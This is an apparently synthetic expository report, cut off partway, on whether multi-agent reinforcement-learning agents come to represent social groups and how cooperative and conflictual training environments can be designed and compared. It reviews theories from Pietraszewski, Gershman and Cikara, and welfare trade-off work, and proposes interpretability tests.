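# Do reinforcement-learning agents form representations of social groups, and does training in cooperation or conflict make the difference?

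## The question and the background it needs

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts in an environment, receives rewards, and changes in ways that bring it more of them. When several such programs train together in one simulated world, they may come to treat one another as members of their own group or of another. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), in *Learning agents that acquire representations of social groups*, asked where and how such a program comes to represent who belongs to which group. They suggested training some programs in a world of conflict and others in a world of cooperation, then examining the trained networks to see what representations each world had produced.

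Leibo and colleagues' text is a short commentary in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* and reports no experiment. It replies to a much longer article, Pietraszewski's *Toward a computational theory of social groups* (2022), which argued that a century of research on groups had never specified what a mind represents when it represents a group. Pietraszewski offered a definition for the case of conflict, based on the roles that agents take when a third party enters a fight. He framed the problem as an engineering one, asking how a robot could see groups. Leibo and colleagues proposed that the robot learn about groups from its own interactions with others, instead of being given a hand-written definition. Researchers would then find out what it had learned.

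No published study appears to have given agents matched training in cooperation and in conflict and then analysed their networks. The closest is *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior* (Köster, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2025), in which agents learned to prefer their own colour in a coordination game. The researchers measured the agents' choices but not their internal states, and they included no conflict condition.

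### Red and blue agents on a grid

Köster and colleagues built a game that will serve as a running example. Eight figures, some red and some blue, move around a two-dimensional grid and collect three kinds of resources. Once two figures have each collected something, either can start an interaction by hitting the other with a short-range beam. They earn more the better their collections match.

A separate agent controls each figure. Each agent is a neural network that receives observations, chooses actions, and changes during training to increase its reward. The network consists of layers of simple units joined by numerical weights. These weights start out random, so at first the figure wanders and fires its beam aimlessly.

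The agent observes an 11-by-11-cell area of the grid as a small picture, with each cell drawn as 8 by 8 pixels. The area extends nine cells ahead of the agent and one behind, and the agent does not see the rest of the grid. Nothing in the picture identifies a cluster of blue pixels as another agent or as a member of a team. Colour here is a group marker, a visible feature that may or may not correspond to group membership.

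At each step the agent picks one of eight actions, which move or turn the figure or fire the beam. It picks according to its policy, a function computed by the network that maps the observation to a probability for each action.

The reward is a number that the environment returns. In this game it is proportional to the dot product of the two collections, which means multiplying the two holdings of each resource and adding up the results. An agent holding four of the first resource and one of the second scores 4 × 3 = 12 with a partner who holds three of the first, and only 1 × 3 = 3 with a partner who holds three of the second. The colour of the partner does not enter into it. What the agent learns to maximise is the expected value of a discounted sum of rewards over time,

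r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where rₜ is the reward t steps ahead and γ, the discount factor, is slightly below one. Köster and colleagues set it to 0.99, at which a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its face value. The network also estimates this sum from its current situation, and the training algorithm uses the estimate as a yardstick. When an action turns out better than the estimate, the algorithm shifts the weights to make that action more probable in similar situations; when it turns out worse, less probable.

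A figure that walks out of the window vanishes from the observation, and a network that used only the current picture would have no trace of it. The agents therefore have a recurrent memory, a set of 256 units whose values carry over from one step to the next. Training determines what the memory retains. The memory matters for the study of groups because a single picture can show colour but not who helped whom a minute ago.

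All the agents learn at the same time, each with its own network and its own reward. *Multiagent cooperation and competition with deep reinforcement learning* notes that this is much harder than learning alone, with few guarantees that the algorithms will converge. The reward for an action depends on what the other agents do, and that keeps changing as they learn. If red agents happen to start avoiding blue ones, the blue agents have fewer chances to learn that interacting with red agents is rewarding. An agent's habits may therefore partly be a response to the other agents' habits.

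As described, the grid is a cooperative environment because agents gain by coordinating with one another. In a conflictual environment, some agents gain by harming others or by taking what the others would have had. The grid would become conflictual if red agents could steal resources from blue ones. For each red agent, the other reds would then be its ingroup and the blues its outgroup, and the reverse would be true for each blue agent.

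### What it means for a network to represent a group

While the agent plays, every unit in its network has a numerical value at each step. In this report, the network represents a property when those values differ in a regular way depending on whether the property is present, and later stages of the computation use the difference. The second condition is needed because the pixels already differ between red and blue figures, so we should expect the values further in to differ too. Finding colour somewhere in the network therefore shows very little.

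Suppose a red agent approaches red figures and avoids blue ones. This is a group bias, a measured tendency to treat ingroup and outgroup members differently. The network's weights might only connect red pixels to forward movement. Its memory might instead hold a record of each individual, and the blue individuals happen to have been poor partners. Or the network might have an internal variable for which figures belong together, that would still work if the two teams swapped colours or gained a new member. Only this last would be a group representation, and the behaviour alone does not distinguish it from the others.

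### The agent that Leibo and colleagues propose

The agents in the running example have a general-purpose network. Leibo and colleagues propose a more structured one, built around options, which are reusable pieces of behaviour such as attacking or defending. One part of the network recognises options in others by compressing what other agents do into a small set of internal variables. Training could shape this part without any reward, for instance by making the variables as informative as possible about the observed behaviour. Some variables may come to stand for the option another agent is carrying out, and others for attributes such as clothing or language. A second part produces options: given a desired change in the social environment, it learns the actions that bring the change about. Reward trains the decision layers between these two parts. Leibo and colleagues expect group membership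 to appear in these layers, because the right response to an approaching agent may depend on whose side it is on. They include no machinery for tracking alliances or for reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, which they say will emerge in training if the agent needs it.

Reward pushes the decision layers towards whatever information improves decisions, so the argument gives a reason to expect them to represent group membership only if knowing it improves the agent's decisions. Knowing it doesn't help in the coordination game above, but it would in a game where reds rob blues. Even then, colour might work just as well as long as colour matches membership.

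Part of this design already existed. Vezhnevets, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *OPtions as REsponses*, built an agent for a version of rock-paper-scissors on a grid, where two players gather rocks, papers or scissors out of each other's sight and then confront one another. To win, a player has to work out what its opponent is collecting and gather the counter to it. During training, though never in play, the learning algorithm has access to what the opponent saw, which it condenses into a variable z with a limited number of values. The estimate of future reward becomes a weighted sum,

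V = Σ q(z | x′) c(x, z)

where x is the agent's own history of observations, x′ is the hidden information, q gives the weight of each value of z, and c is the reward to be expected under that value. Since z has to help predict reward, it keeps only the part of the hidden information that bears on reward. Each value of z has its own option attached, a way of playing suited to that kind of opponent. In play, where x′ is out of reach, the agent guesses z from its own observations, and training pulls the guess towards q. The resulting agent coped with opponents it had never met, where conventional designs did badly.

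This is encouraging for the larger proposal, but z falls well short of a group representation. It sorts opponents' states by the response they call for. The same player falls into one class when carrying rocks and another when carrying paper, but its group membership should not depend on what it carries.

Leibo and colleagues reject the idea that learning from experience means starting from a blank slate. When trained on natural images, convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image, develop edge-detecting units like those of the primary visual cortex. Fully connected networks, in which every unit receives the entire image, do not develop such units from the same images. Every network's architecture favours some solutions over others before training begins, so designers still have to decide which built-in preferences suit the problem.

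The same holds for the agents that Köster and colleagues call tabula rasa. Their weights start out random, and they have no built-in preference for their own kind. But the filters in their first layer are eight pixels wide and move in steps of eight, the size of one cell, so the network processes the world object by object from the first step of training. This design is sensible, and it gives the agents a substantial head start.

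Pietraszewski liked the commentary but added a caution in his reply. He sees reinforcement learning as a framework for asking what must be put into a system so that it can learn, not as an explanation of how anything is learned. He wanted it paired with an analysis of the environment, covering what outcomes the agent would meet and which mistakes it would need protection from. Anyone who runs the experiment will need that analysis, especially if the agents trained on conflict show no group representation. Conflict may not produce one, but it is also possible that the environment never made membership worth knowing, or that the network had no convenient way of encoding it.

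### What the human studies lead one to expect

Social psychologists have disagreed for decades about what it takes to turn one group against another, and their best-known findings lead to different predictions about trained agents. Those findings are about what people did and felt. Using them to predict what a network represents requires assuming that agents with a stronger bias also represent groups more clearly, which may well be false.

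In the Robbers Cave study of 1954, Muzafer Sherif and colleagues brought two groups of boys to a summer camp in Oklahoma and had them compete for prizes that only one group could win. The groups began insulting each other and raiding each other's cabins. Contact alone did little to reduce the hostility, but working together on tasks that neither group could manage alone, such as restoring the camp's water supply, reduced it considerably. On this view, hostility comes from competition over things both sides want. Agents trained in conflict should then show stronger group bias and, if the assumption holds, a clearer group representation. Agents that need agents of the other colour to earn anything should show little of either.

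Henri Tajfel's minimal-group experiments, which began around 1970, suggest that competition is not necessary for group bias. He and his colleagues divided people by trivial criteria, such as a preference for one abstract painter over another, and asked them to allocate money. In the standard form of the task, as *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) describes it, the participant divides resources between two recipients, knowing only which group each belongs to. People tend to favour the recipient from their own group. If this result carried over directly to reinforcement-learning agents, red and blue agents would show a bias even where colour has no bearing on reward, and the bias would be about as strong after cooperation as after conflict.

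Tajfel's experiment is difficult to carry over to agents because his participants had lived among groups all their lives. Köster and colleagues point out that the participants' behaviour in the laboratory may be a habit learned in a world where group membership usually matters, and that an agent starting from random weights has no such habit. The test is therefore more informative after training. One would train agents in a world with real teams, assign them to new and meaningless ones (green and yellow, say), and see whether they favour their new teammates at once. If they did, it would be evidence that they had learned something about groups in general, beyond a response to red and blue.

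Gordon Allport's 1954 contact hypothesis holds that contact between groups reduces prejudice, especially when the groups cooperate as equals and treat each other with respect. For trained agents, this predicts that bias will fall as rewarding encounters with the outgroup accumulate, but not as encounters that end in robbery do. Familiarity alone may account for some of this reduction. An agent that has met few blue figures has had little chance to learn how rewarding they are or to tell them apart, and could end up avoiding them even without conflict.

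This last possibility complicates the comparison that Leibo and colleagues suggested, because cooperative and conflictual environments will usually differ in the amount of contact between agents as well as in its kind. Agents meet often when they gain from one another and learn to keep away from those that rob them. Unless the experimenter holds the amount of contact equal, a stronger bias after conflict could be due either to the competition Sherif described or to having met fewer strangers.

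## Deciding what would count as a group representation

An experimenter looking for a group representation inside a network first has to decide what would count as one. Psychologists' definitions of a group usually include a shared identity, mutual obligations, or people who think of themselves as "we". Pietraszewski objects that such definitions help only those who already know what a group is. An engineer who is told that group members support one another still has to ask what counts as support, and the answer will probably rely on the notion of a group.

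Pietraszewski also objects to the common picture of a group as a container with its members inside, because knowing which container individuals are in is not enough to know what to expect of them. The same objection applies to a network that sorts figures into red and blue, since it could sort them perfectly without the sorting affecting what it computes about who will do what to whom. Pietraszewski therefore wanted a definition that includes the consequences of membership, and he worked one out for conflict.

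### Four ways into a fight

Pietraszewski defines conflict as agents imposing costs on one another in response to what others do. Two agents can fight indefinitely without any groups being involved, so groups become relevant only when there is a third agent. Suppose A attacks B while C stands by. Each of the three can attack either of the others, which makes six possible attacks, and four of these involve C as attacker or target. Pietraszewski names each of the four and identifies the two roles in it that members of the same group would fill.

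| Sequence | What follows A's attack on B | Who belongs together |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | A attacks C | B and C |
| Alliance | C attacks B | A and C |
| Displacement | B attacks C | A and C |
| Defence | C attacks A | B and C |

C takes a side in alliance and defence, but may have done nothing in generalisation and displacement. In generalisation, the attacker goes on to attack the victim's associate, and in displacement, the victim attacks the attacker's associate.

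The letters stand for roles, so the same individual can be A in one episode and C in the next. On this theory, representing two agents as members of one group means expecting them to fill these pairs of roles with respect to one another. The expectation is probabilistic, and an observer can use it to infer that agents form a group from the roles they fill, or to predict their roles after learning that they form a group.

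Pietraszewski requires all four sequences because any one of them can have another cause. A bystander may attack the aggressor simply because the attack was wrong. Tatone, who commented on the article, pointed out that displacement also happens in a dominance hierarchy. Pietraszewski agreed and added that both descriptions may be true at once, as when ethnic groups within a society are also ranks. People should see agents as less of a group when they fill only some of the roles towards one another.

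The figures in the running example cannot hurt one another, but suppose they could. A can rob B of 5 points while C is nearby, but A would lose 10 points if C attacked. (The numbers are invented.) If C belongs with B, C will probably defend B, say with a probability of 0.6, so the robbery is worth 5 − 0.6 × 10 = −1 point to A on average. If C belongs with A, C is unlikely to defend B, say with a probability of 0.1, and the robbery is worth 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 4 points. A should therefore rob B only in the second case, although B and the loot are the same in both. Whom C belongs with also affects what C may do and what may happen to it. C may join the robbery or be attacked by B if it belongs with A, and may attack A or become A's next victim if it belongs with B.

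In such a world, an agent that can distinguish these cases gets more reward than one that cannot, so training could produce a variable for group membership. The experimenter can also test for this distinction from behavior alone, by checking whether A's readiness to attack B depends on the allegiance of a third agent, C, that has not yet acted.

The scheme extends to larger groups by putting many agents into one role. If a blue figure robs a red one and the reds take revenge on a different blue, they are treating the blues as substitutes for one another. Pietraszewski takes this substitution to be the main function of a social identity. Membership also depends on who else is involved. Two sides in a civil war may unite against an invader and then fill the roles of a single group. A network unit that is active for red and inactive for blue could not represent such a change by itself.

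Pietraszewski presented no experiments, and Ratner, Hamilton and Brewer (2022), in *On vagueness and parochialism in psychological research on groups*, criticised him for relying on intuition as much as the psychologists he attacked. They also called his reasoning tautological, because his diagrams label some agents as group members and then "predict" that they will behave as group members. He replied that researchers need a theory to know which evidence to look for, and that every definition is a tautology in this sense. His definition would be a problem only if its terms already assumed the concept of a group, and "A attacks C" does not assume it.

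That answers the objection as far as the definition goes, but an experimenter could still reason in a circle by inferring the groups from the attacks and then reporting that the groups predict the attacks. To avoid this, the experimenter can infer membership from some of the sequences and test it on others. For instance, after a newcomer defends a red figure, the experimenter can test whether the agent expects blue victims of red attacks to respond by attacking the newcomer. Pietraszewski predicts that evidence from one sequence should raise the expectation of the rest.

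Studies of infants provide some evidence for him. Pun and Baron (2022), in *Developmental antecedents of representing "group" behavior*, describe one in which 16-month-olds watched two agents from opposing groups clash. The infants were more surprised when the agents' partners then cooperated than when the partners also clashed, which fits generalisation. In another study, nine-month-olds who had seen such a clash expected an uninvolved group member to push an outgroup member off a platform, which fits alliance and defence. Pun and Baron cite no evidence for displacement.

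### Colour, proximity and the limit to conflict

The definition does not mention colour. Pietraszewski calls such features ancillary attributes, and counts physical closeness, general similarity and shared experiences among them. They help an observer guess who will take whose side, but they are not what makes someone a member of a group. Students sitting an exam together share a room and a task, yet they are less of a group than students who assemble to burn the books of a despised minority. Whether people are a group in a conflict would depend on whether they fill the roles, not on whether they wear the same badge.

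Conduct should therefore override colour when the two disagree, and colour should then count for less as a clue. This would be easy to test on a grid where figures can attack one another. The experimenter could have a red figure repeatedly defend blue ones against other reds, and see whether a trained agent still treats it as a red. If so, the agent is relying on colour as a group marker.

Several commentators thought proximity or cooperation was too important to be called ancillary. Pietraszewski answered that he meant ancillary to conflict, and that either could well be central to some other part of how people understand groups. His four sequences contain only harm and don't describe agents helping one another.

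He concludes that reciprocity cannot cover both conflict and cooperation. Direct reciprocity, in which A and C repay each other's favours, yields alliance at best. Indirect reciprocity, in which agents pass on what they have received to someone else, yields displacement and, on a generous reading, defence, but neither kind yields generalisation. A robot that ran on reciprocity also could not side with a domestic rival against an invader, because its relation to the rival would be the same whoever else was there. He therefore expects a complete theory to need a separate set of events for cooperation. He suggests starting with exchanges of help but does not develop the idea.

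Infants seem to have expectations of this other kind. Pun and Baron report that at 17 to 19 months, infants expect members of a group to help one another but not outsiders, even when there is no conflict. At 18 months, they expect insiders and outsiders to be treated equally when resources are plentiful, but expect insiders to get priority when resources are scarce.

The limit matters when comparing training in cooperation with training in conflict, because the theory defines a group representation only for conflict. Agents from a world without attacks have had no opportunity to learn what follows an attack. If both populations were tested for the four sequences alone, the design of the test would guarantee that the agents trained in conflict did better. The comparison needs a definition that applies to both worlds, and Pietraszewski's two main rivals each offer one.

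### Groups as patterns of agreement

Latent structure learning is the idea that people infer hidden ("latent") groups from the way individuals behave, much as one might guess the political parties in a parliament from the voting record. Gershman and Cikara (2020), in *Social-Structure Learning*, formalise it with Bayes' rule:

P(grouping | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | grouping) × P(grouping)

An observer sees how individuals behave and infers how probable a particular division into groups is. That probability is proportional to the probability of the behaviour if the division were the true one, multiplied by how plausible the division was beforehand. Individuals who make the same choices tend to end up in the same group, even if those choices neither help nor harm anyone, and each new observation can change the division.

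People might instead simply count how often someone agrees with them. *Social structure learning in human anterior insula* (Lau, Gershman and Cikara, 2020) used a task that separates the two explanations. Participants gave their own position on a political issue, guessed the positions of three other agents, A, B and C, and then learned the true ones. After eight issues, they chose whether to side with A or B on a ninth issue without knowing either agent's position. A and B had agreed with the participant equally often, so a count of agreements gave no reason to prefer either. C's answers varied between blocks, so that the participant, B and C formed a cluster in some blocks, while B and C formed a cluster without the participant in others.

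In earlier behavioural experiments with this design, participants sided with B more often when C's answers placed B in a cluster with them. This clustering still affected their choices when the experimenters gave everyone explicit labels that put B in a different group from the participant. In the brain-imaging study, Lau and colleagues found that activity in the right anterior insula tracked the estimates based on group structure, and that variation in this signal improved the prediction of whom participants chose. A signal in the pregenual anterior cingulate cortex tracked similarity but did not improve the prediction.

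The design would work well for trained agents. It gives the chooser the same direct experience with two candidates and varies only how a third party relates to them. If an agent's choice changes with those relationships, it must be using more than its own history with the candidates.

An agent that learned in this way would encode something like a probability for each possible division of the others into groups. Eight agents can be divided in 4,140 ways, so a network would presumably hold a rough summary instead of a list. A more serious problem is that agents who behave alike need not be on the same side. Two opposing goalkeepers behave more like each other than like the strikers on their own teams. On the grid, a red and a blue figure that both collect the first resource would fall into one cluster, whatever their colours. The formula can accommodate teams with a division of labour if the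 term P(behaviour | grouping) describes how teammates' actions fit together. But that term would then contain the substance of the theory, and the general idea of latent structure does not specify what it should be.

Cikara offered the approach as an alternative to Pietraszewski's theory, with the advantages that it does not require conflict and already has experimental support. Pietraszewski admired the experiments but did not accept that they competed with his theory. He argued that they relate people's choice of ally to patterns of agreement but leave open what it is to represent those people as a group. Agreement in opinion is also only one kind of similarity, and other kinds, such as shared fate, fail badly as guides to group membership. In displacement, B and C both come under attack, yet C belongs with A.

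His reply is somewhat persuasive, since a cluster with no consequences is only another container. But in the experiments, the clusters did change which ally people chose. For trained agents, the two proposals can be combined. Latent structure learning describes how an agent might discover who belongs together, in either kind of world, and the roles describe what it should then expect if a fight breaks out.

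### Groups as concern for one another's payoffs

Qi, Vul and colleagues (2022), in *Triadic conflict "primitives" can be reduced to welfare trade-off ratios*, argue that something simpler lies beneath the four sequences. A welfare trade-off ratio measures how much one individual values another's welfare relative to its own. If A receives payoff v_A and B receives v_B, then A acts to increase

u_A = v_A + λ_AB × v_B

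where λ_AB is A's ratio towards B. When it is positive, A will accept some cost to benefit B, and when it is negative, A will accept some cost to harm B. Qi and colleagues assume for simplicity that the ratio is the same in both directions.

A's attack on B is evidence that λ_AB is negative. If C then attacks B (alliance) or B attacks C (displacement), λ_BC must be negative too. Qi and colleagues infer the third relation from structural balance theory, which holds that relations among three parties tend to settle into patterns where the product of the three signs is positive. Since two signs are negative, the third must be positive, so A and C must be on good terms. If instead A attacks C (generalisation) or C attacks A (defence), λ_AC is negative, and B and C must be on good terms. In each case, Pietraszewski assigns the friendly pair to the same group.

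Agents have these ratios even when nobody is fighting. Three agents whose ratios toward one another are all positive would count as one group, and an observer could learn this from seeing them help each other. Radkani, Thomas and Saxe (2022), in *Advantages and limitations of representing groups in terms of recursive utilities*, make a similar proposal without assuming that concern is mutual. C's defence of A shows that C cares about A, but it is much weaker evidence that A would do the same for C. Neither team of commentators thinks concern captures everything about groups. Qi and colleagues note that members of the United States Congress belong to one body and may detest each other. Radkani and colleagues add that concern does not capture differences of power or responsibility, such as those between a parent and a small child.

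An agent that worked this way would hold a number for each pair of individuals. Eight agents form 28 pairs, which would require 56 numbers if concern can be one-sided. A group variable would need only eight labels. The balance rule removes much of this difference. If every set of three is balanced, the signs of one agent's seven relations determine the other 21, because two agents are friendly exactly when that agent has the same relation to both. That agent and its friends then form one camp, and everyone else forms the other. Perfectly balanced relations therefore carry the same information as a division into two camps, one of them possibly empty. A division into three mutually hostile gangs is not balanced, because one member of each makes a set with three negative relations, which the rule forbids.

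Pietraszewski called the reduction to pairwise ratios greedy. Any computer program can be written as zeros and ones, he argued, but the program is not just zeros and ones. Many species have pairwise relationships but far fewer have relationships that involve third parties, which should not happen if pairwise ratios were enough. In his view, ratios are inputs to a group representation and can also be outputs of it, but they do not specify what a mind should do with them. He made the same reply to Radkani and colleagues.

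The argument from other species succeeds against an account based on ratios alone. But Qi and colleagues also use the balance rule, which already covers relations among three agents, and this brings their account close to Pietraszewski's. He more or less concedes this when he says that ratios with the right rules for third parties would be his own account in different language.

A reinforcement-learning agent that receives only its own reward has no term for anyone else's payoff in its objective, so its true ratios are all zero. It may still behave as if it cared about another agent, because both gain from the same outcomes or because helping brings it more reward later. Other agents could benefit from encoding these apparent ratios. An experimenter who measures them learns how the agent behaves, but should not infer a motive that training never gave it.

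### Learning the representation

Pietraszewski took the proposal of Leibo and colleagues as a way of getting the representation he had described into a system, rather than as another rival to his own, so the definition still has to be settled separately. He was glad that they took seriously the credit assignment problem, the difficulty of working out which earlier action deserves the credit or blame for a later reward. He singled out an arrangement in which a "manager" receives reward from the world, sets shorter-term goals for a "worker", and rewards the worker for reaching them. This helps the system learn about delayed consequences.

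In group conflict, consequences often arrive late. In Pietraszewski's example, the owner of stolen cattle avenges the theft a month or a year afterwards. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Köster and colleagues used, an agent deciding whether to steal gives a reprisal 500 steps later less than 1 per cent of the weight it would give an immediate one. It therefore has almost no incentive to consider who might avenge its victim unless revenge comes quickly. If such an agent shows no sign of tracking groups, delay is one explanation to rule out before concluding anything about conflict.

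### Group behaviour without a group variable

The definitions so far concern what an agent encodes. Gray, Rand and colleagues (2014), in *The Emergence of "Us and Them" in 80 Lines of Code*, show that group-like behaviour can emerge when much less is encoded. Their simulated agents follow fixed rules and do not learn by reinforcement. All the agents begin identical, with no colour, team or shared goal. The program stores only a closeness value between 0 and 1 for each pair, starting at 0.5.

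In each round the program picks two agents at random, and they meet with a probability equal to their closeness. When they meet, they play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If both cooperate, each gains 1 point, and if both defect, each loses 1. If only one defects, it gains 3 and the other loses 3. Each agent cooperates with a probability also equal to the pair's closeness.

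Two rules then change the numbers. Under reciprocity, if two agents both cooperated, the gap between their closeness and 1 shrinks by a factor r. With r = 2, a closeness of 0.70 rises to 0.85. If both defected, their closeness shrinks by the factor r, and if only one did, it stays the same. Under transitivity, two agents that have just cooperated compare how close each is to every third agent, and the one with the milder opinion (nearer to 0.5) moves towards the other's by a factor t. If one is at 0.62 towards a third agent and its partner is at 0.10, then with t = 2 the 0.62 is halved to 0.31.

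Gray and colleagues ran the simulation with 50 agents and whole-number values of r and t from 1 to 10. Whenever both rules applied (r and t above 1), the population split into completely distinct groups whose members cooperated with one another and defected against outsiders. The average payoff was 0.47, compared with 0.24 under reciprocity alone and 0 with neither rule.

An observer of the finished population would clearly see ingroup cooperation and outgroup defection, though no part of the program represents a group. The program stores only one closeness value for each of the 1,225 pairs of agents. An experimenter using a classifier could also be misled, because agents in the same group end up close to the same others. A classifier given one agent's 49 closeness values should have little trouble identifying its group, even though the program never computes group membership or uses it.

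Even a test with newcomers might mislead. Under the program's rules, a new agent with a closeness of 0.5 to everyone would pick up its partner's friends and enemies after cooperating with it once. With t = 2, its closeness to a confirmed enemy of that partner would drop to 0.25 without the two having met. The newcomer would then behave as if it understood which side it was on, even though the program has no group variable. Trying to move an agent into another group would reveal the difference, because one would have to change its closeness to each member of both groups separately, whereas with a group variable a single change would update its relations with everyone.

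### A checklist for trained agents

A network may thus seem to represent groups when it encodes only colour, a record of each individual, or how much reward to expect from a figure, which will differ between teams whenever the teams treat the agent differently. Its behaviour may also look grouped without any group variable, as in the simulation. The tests in the table are a proposal for distinguishing these cases from a real group representation. They draw on the theories above and on the requirements that a group variable should carry over to new individuals and markers and affect what the agent does.

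| Test | What the experimenter does | What a group representation should produce | What the test mainly rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| New individuals | Adds a figure in a neutral colour and lets the agent watch it side with one red | The agent treats it like the other reds | A record of each individual |
| New markers | Gives both teams new colours and lets the agent watch who sides with whom | The same internal variable separates the teams again | Encoding of colour |
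| Coding relative to the self | Moves the agent to the other team and leaves the rest unchanged | Ingroup and outgroup swap places | Encoding of colour |
| Third-party behaviour | Shows a dispute between others in which the agent has no stake | The network's state predicts who will side with whom | Encoding of expected reward |
| Effect on action | Changes the variable inside the network | The agent's conduct changes towards the whole group at once | Group-like behaviour with no group variable |

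None of these tests is conclusive alone, and an agent can pass some of them without representing groups. If the new individual wears red, the agent can pass by responding to colour. If the experimenter recolours familiar figures that the agent can recognise in some other way, it can pass by remembering individuals. A safer test introduces unfamiliar figures in unfamiliar colours, whose allegiances the agent can learn only by watching them.

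Testing whether a network codes teams relative to itself requires a network that has played on both teams during training. Otherwise, switching teams puts it in an unfamiliar situation, and failure would mean little. The network might also hold a fixed map of the teams and separately record which one is its own. That would still count as a group representation, even though the map would not change when the agent switched sides. The test should therefore require a swap only in the information that reaches the agent's decisions.

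Expected reward is harder to rule out than colour because it also reverses when the agent changes groups. Once an agent joins the blues, blue figures become safe and red ones dangerous, so a network that encodes only danger will show the reversal. To control for this, the experimenter can follow Lau and colleagues and compare figures from different groups that have been equally rewarding to the agent. A network that encodes only reward should not distinguish between them.

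Disputes in which the agent has no stake serve the same purpose, but training gives a network no reason to predict events that never affect its reward. The outcome of other agents' disputes should therefore sometimes affect the agent's reward during training, and the experimenter should remove that stake only for the test. A classifier used to read the prediction from the network's internal state may also find information that the network does not use, as it would in the simulation by Gray and colleagues. The test of effect on action is meant to detect this.

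A network may well pass some tests and fail others. For example, one that generalises to new individuals but not to new colours has learned a category tied to particular colours, which is more than a record of individuals but less than a general notion of sides. Reporting each test separately shows such differences, which a single verdict would hide.

To compare cooperation with conflict fairly, the third-party test also needs to replace the dispute with an event that both populations have seen equally often, such as a figure choosing which of two others to approach. Agents from the cooperative world may never have seen an attack, and agents from the conflictual one may have seen little help, so Pietraszewski's sequences suit only the second population and exchanges of help would favour the first. If an agent has watched who belongs with whom, its network should predict the figure's choice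 whichever world the agent comes from.

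## Designing cooperative and conflictual environments that can be compared

Ideally, the two training environments would differ only in whether the agents cooperate or are in conflict. This is hard to arrange because changing how agents treat one another tends to change how often they meet, how much reward they receive and how hard the task is, and any of these could affect what the networks represent. The rewards are the easiest place to start, because an experimenter can adjust them without changing the map, the agents' appearance or the available actions.

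### One game under three reward rules

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, borrow a distinction from the economist Thomas Schelling. Participants' incentives may align completely, conflict completely, or partly align and partly conflict. Schelling called the last case mixed motive. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard mixed-motive game. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), in *Melting Pot 2.0*, use a version with the following rewards, with the agent's own reward first in each pair.

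| Individual reward | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting always pays the individual more. Now suppose the experimenter pools the rewards and gives each agent the average.

| Shared reward | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Agent defects | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

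Cooperating is now the better choice in every case. If the experimenter instead gives each agent its own reward minus the other's, the game becomes zero-sum, and an agent can gain only if the other loses.

| Zero-sum reward | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 0, 0 | −5, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, −5 | 0, 0 |

McKee and colleagues trained agents under a graded rule of this kind. At each moment an angle describes how reward is split between an agent and the rest of its group:

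θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

Each agent has a target angle, which represents how reward should be divided between itself and the others, and it loses reward in proportion to how far the actual division is from that target. A target of 0° favours outcomes in which only the agent earns, 45° favours equal earnings, and 90° favours outcomes in which only the others earn. In a game where apples stop growing back once a patch is empty, populations with a target of 90° collectively earned about 1,553 points, compared with 588 at 0°. But most of the reward went to a small proportion of the agents.

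Shared reward makes learning harder, because an agent that receives the group's average has trouble working out which of its own actions raised it. Agapiou and colleagues trained agents on pooled reward in dozens of games, and overall these agents did worse than self-interested ones, although they did better in some harsh dilemmas. If an experimenter compared a shared-reward population with a zero-sum one, the two would therefore differ in how clear the learning signal was, as well as in cooperation and conflict. It seems better to let each agent keep its own reward in both conditions and to make the game's payoffs cooperative or conflictual.

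### Scarcity and aggression in Gathering

Conflict can also arise when agents get no reward for harming each other. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) showed this with a game called Gathering, in which two agents collect apples worth 1 point each. Each apple grows back after a fixed delay. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Hits earn no points, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself.

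The experimenters varied how fast apples grew back and how long an agent removed by the beam stayed out of the game. After 40 million steps of training, they measured how often agents fired the beam per step in which both were present. Agents fired more often when apples were scarce or removals were long. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted.

In a companion game, Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a prey and earn more if both are nearby when it is captured. The wolves hunted together more when the bonus for joint captures was larger, and when they could be farther away and still earn it. Leibo and colleagues then paired agents trained in the harsher settings with agents trained in the milder ones and tabulated their average rewards. Both games could produce the payoff table of a prisoner's dilemma, but they differed in which behavior was harder to learn. Agents with larger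 networks attacked more in Gathering, where hitting a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples. In Wolfpack, they cooperated more, because hunting together takes more skill than hunting alone.

These experiments had only two agents, so they cannot show whether agents learn to represent groups. Each agent also appeared blue in its own view, light blue to a teammate and red to an opponent, so agents did not need to work out who their opponents were.

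Later work added more players, agents with memory, and attacks that also lowered the attacker's score. In McKee and colleagues' games, five agents played at a time and could punish one another with a beam that took 50 points from the target and 1 from the user. Selfish populations fired heavily at first and then learned to stop, though they still failed to manage their shared resources. In Gathering, where firing carried no penalty, when beam use changed, it almost always rose. The games differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but an experimenter who relies on scarcity to produce conflict should check that the agents actually fought.

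### When group membership is worth knowing

Scarcity and zero-sum rewards give an agent a reason to fight, but not a reason to learn who belongs with whom. That reason exists only if the agent's payoffs depend on group membership, which can be so with or without conflict. The dependence has a natural measure:

value of group information = best expected reward with it − best expected reward without it

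In symbols, where g is the other's group, a the agent's action and r the reward,

V = E_g[ max_a E(r | a, g) ] − max_a E(r | a)

An informed agent can pick the best action for each group separately. An uninformed one has to pick a single action for everyone.

Four small worlds, with invented numbers, illustrate the measure. The agent meets one figure at a time and can interact with it or keep away. Keeping away gives a reward of 0.

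Suppose two equally common groups have different conventions. One always brings the first resource to a meeting, and the other always brings the second. The agent has to choose its own resource beforehand, and it earns 1 point if the resources match and 0 if they don't. If it knows the other's group, it always matches and earns 1 point, and if not, it matches half the time and earns 0.5 on average. Knowing the group is therefore worth 0.5 points per meeting, even though nobody harms anybody.

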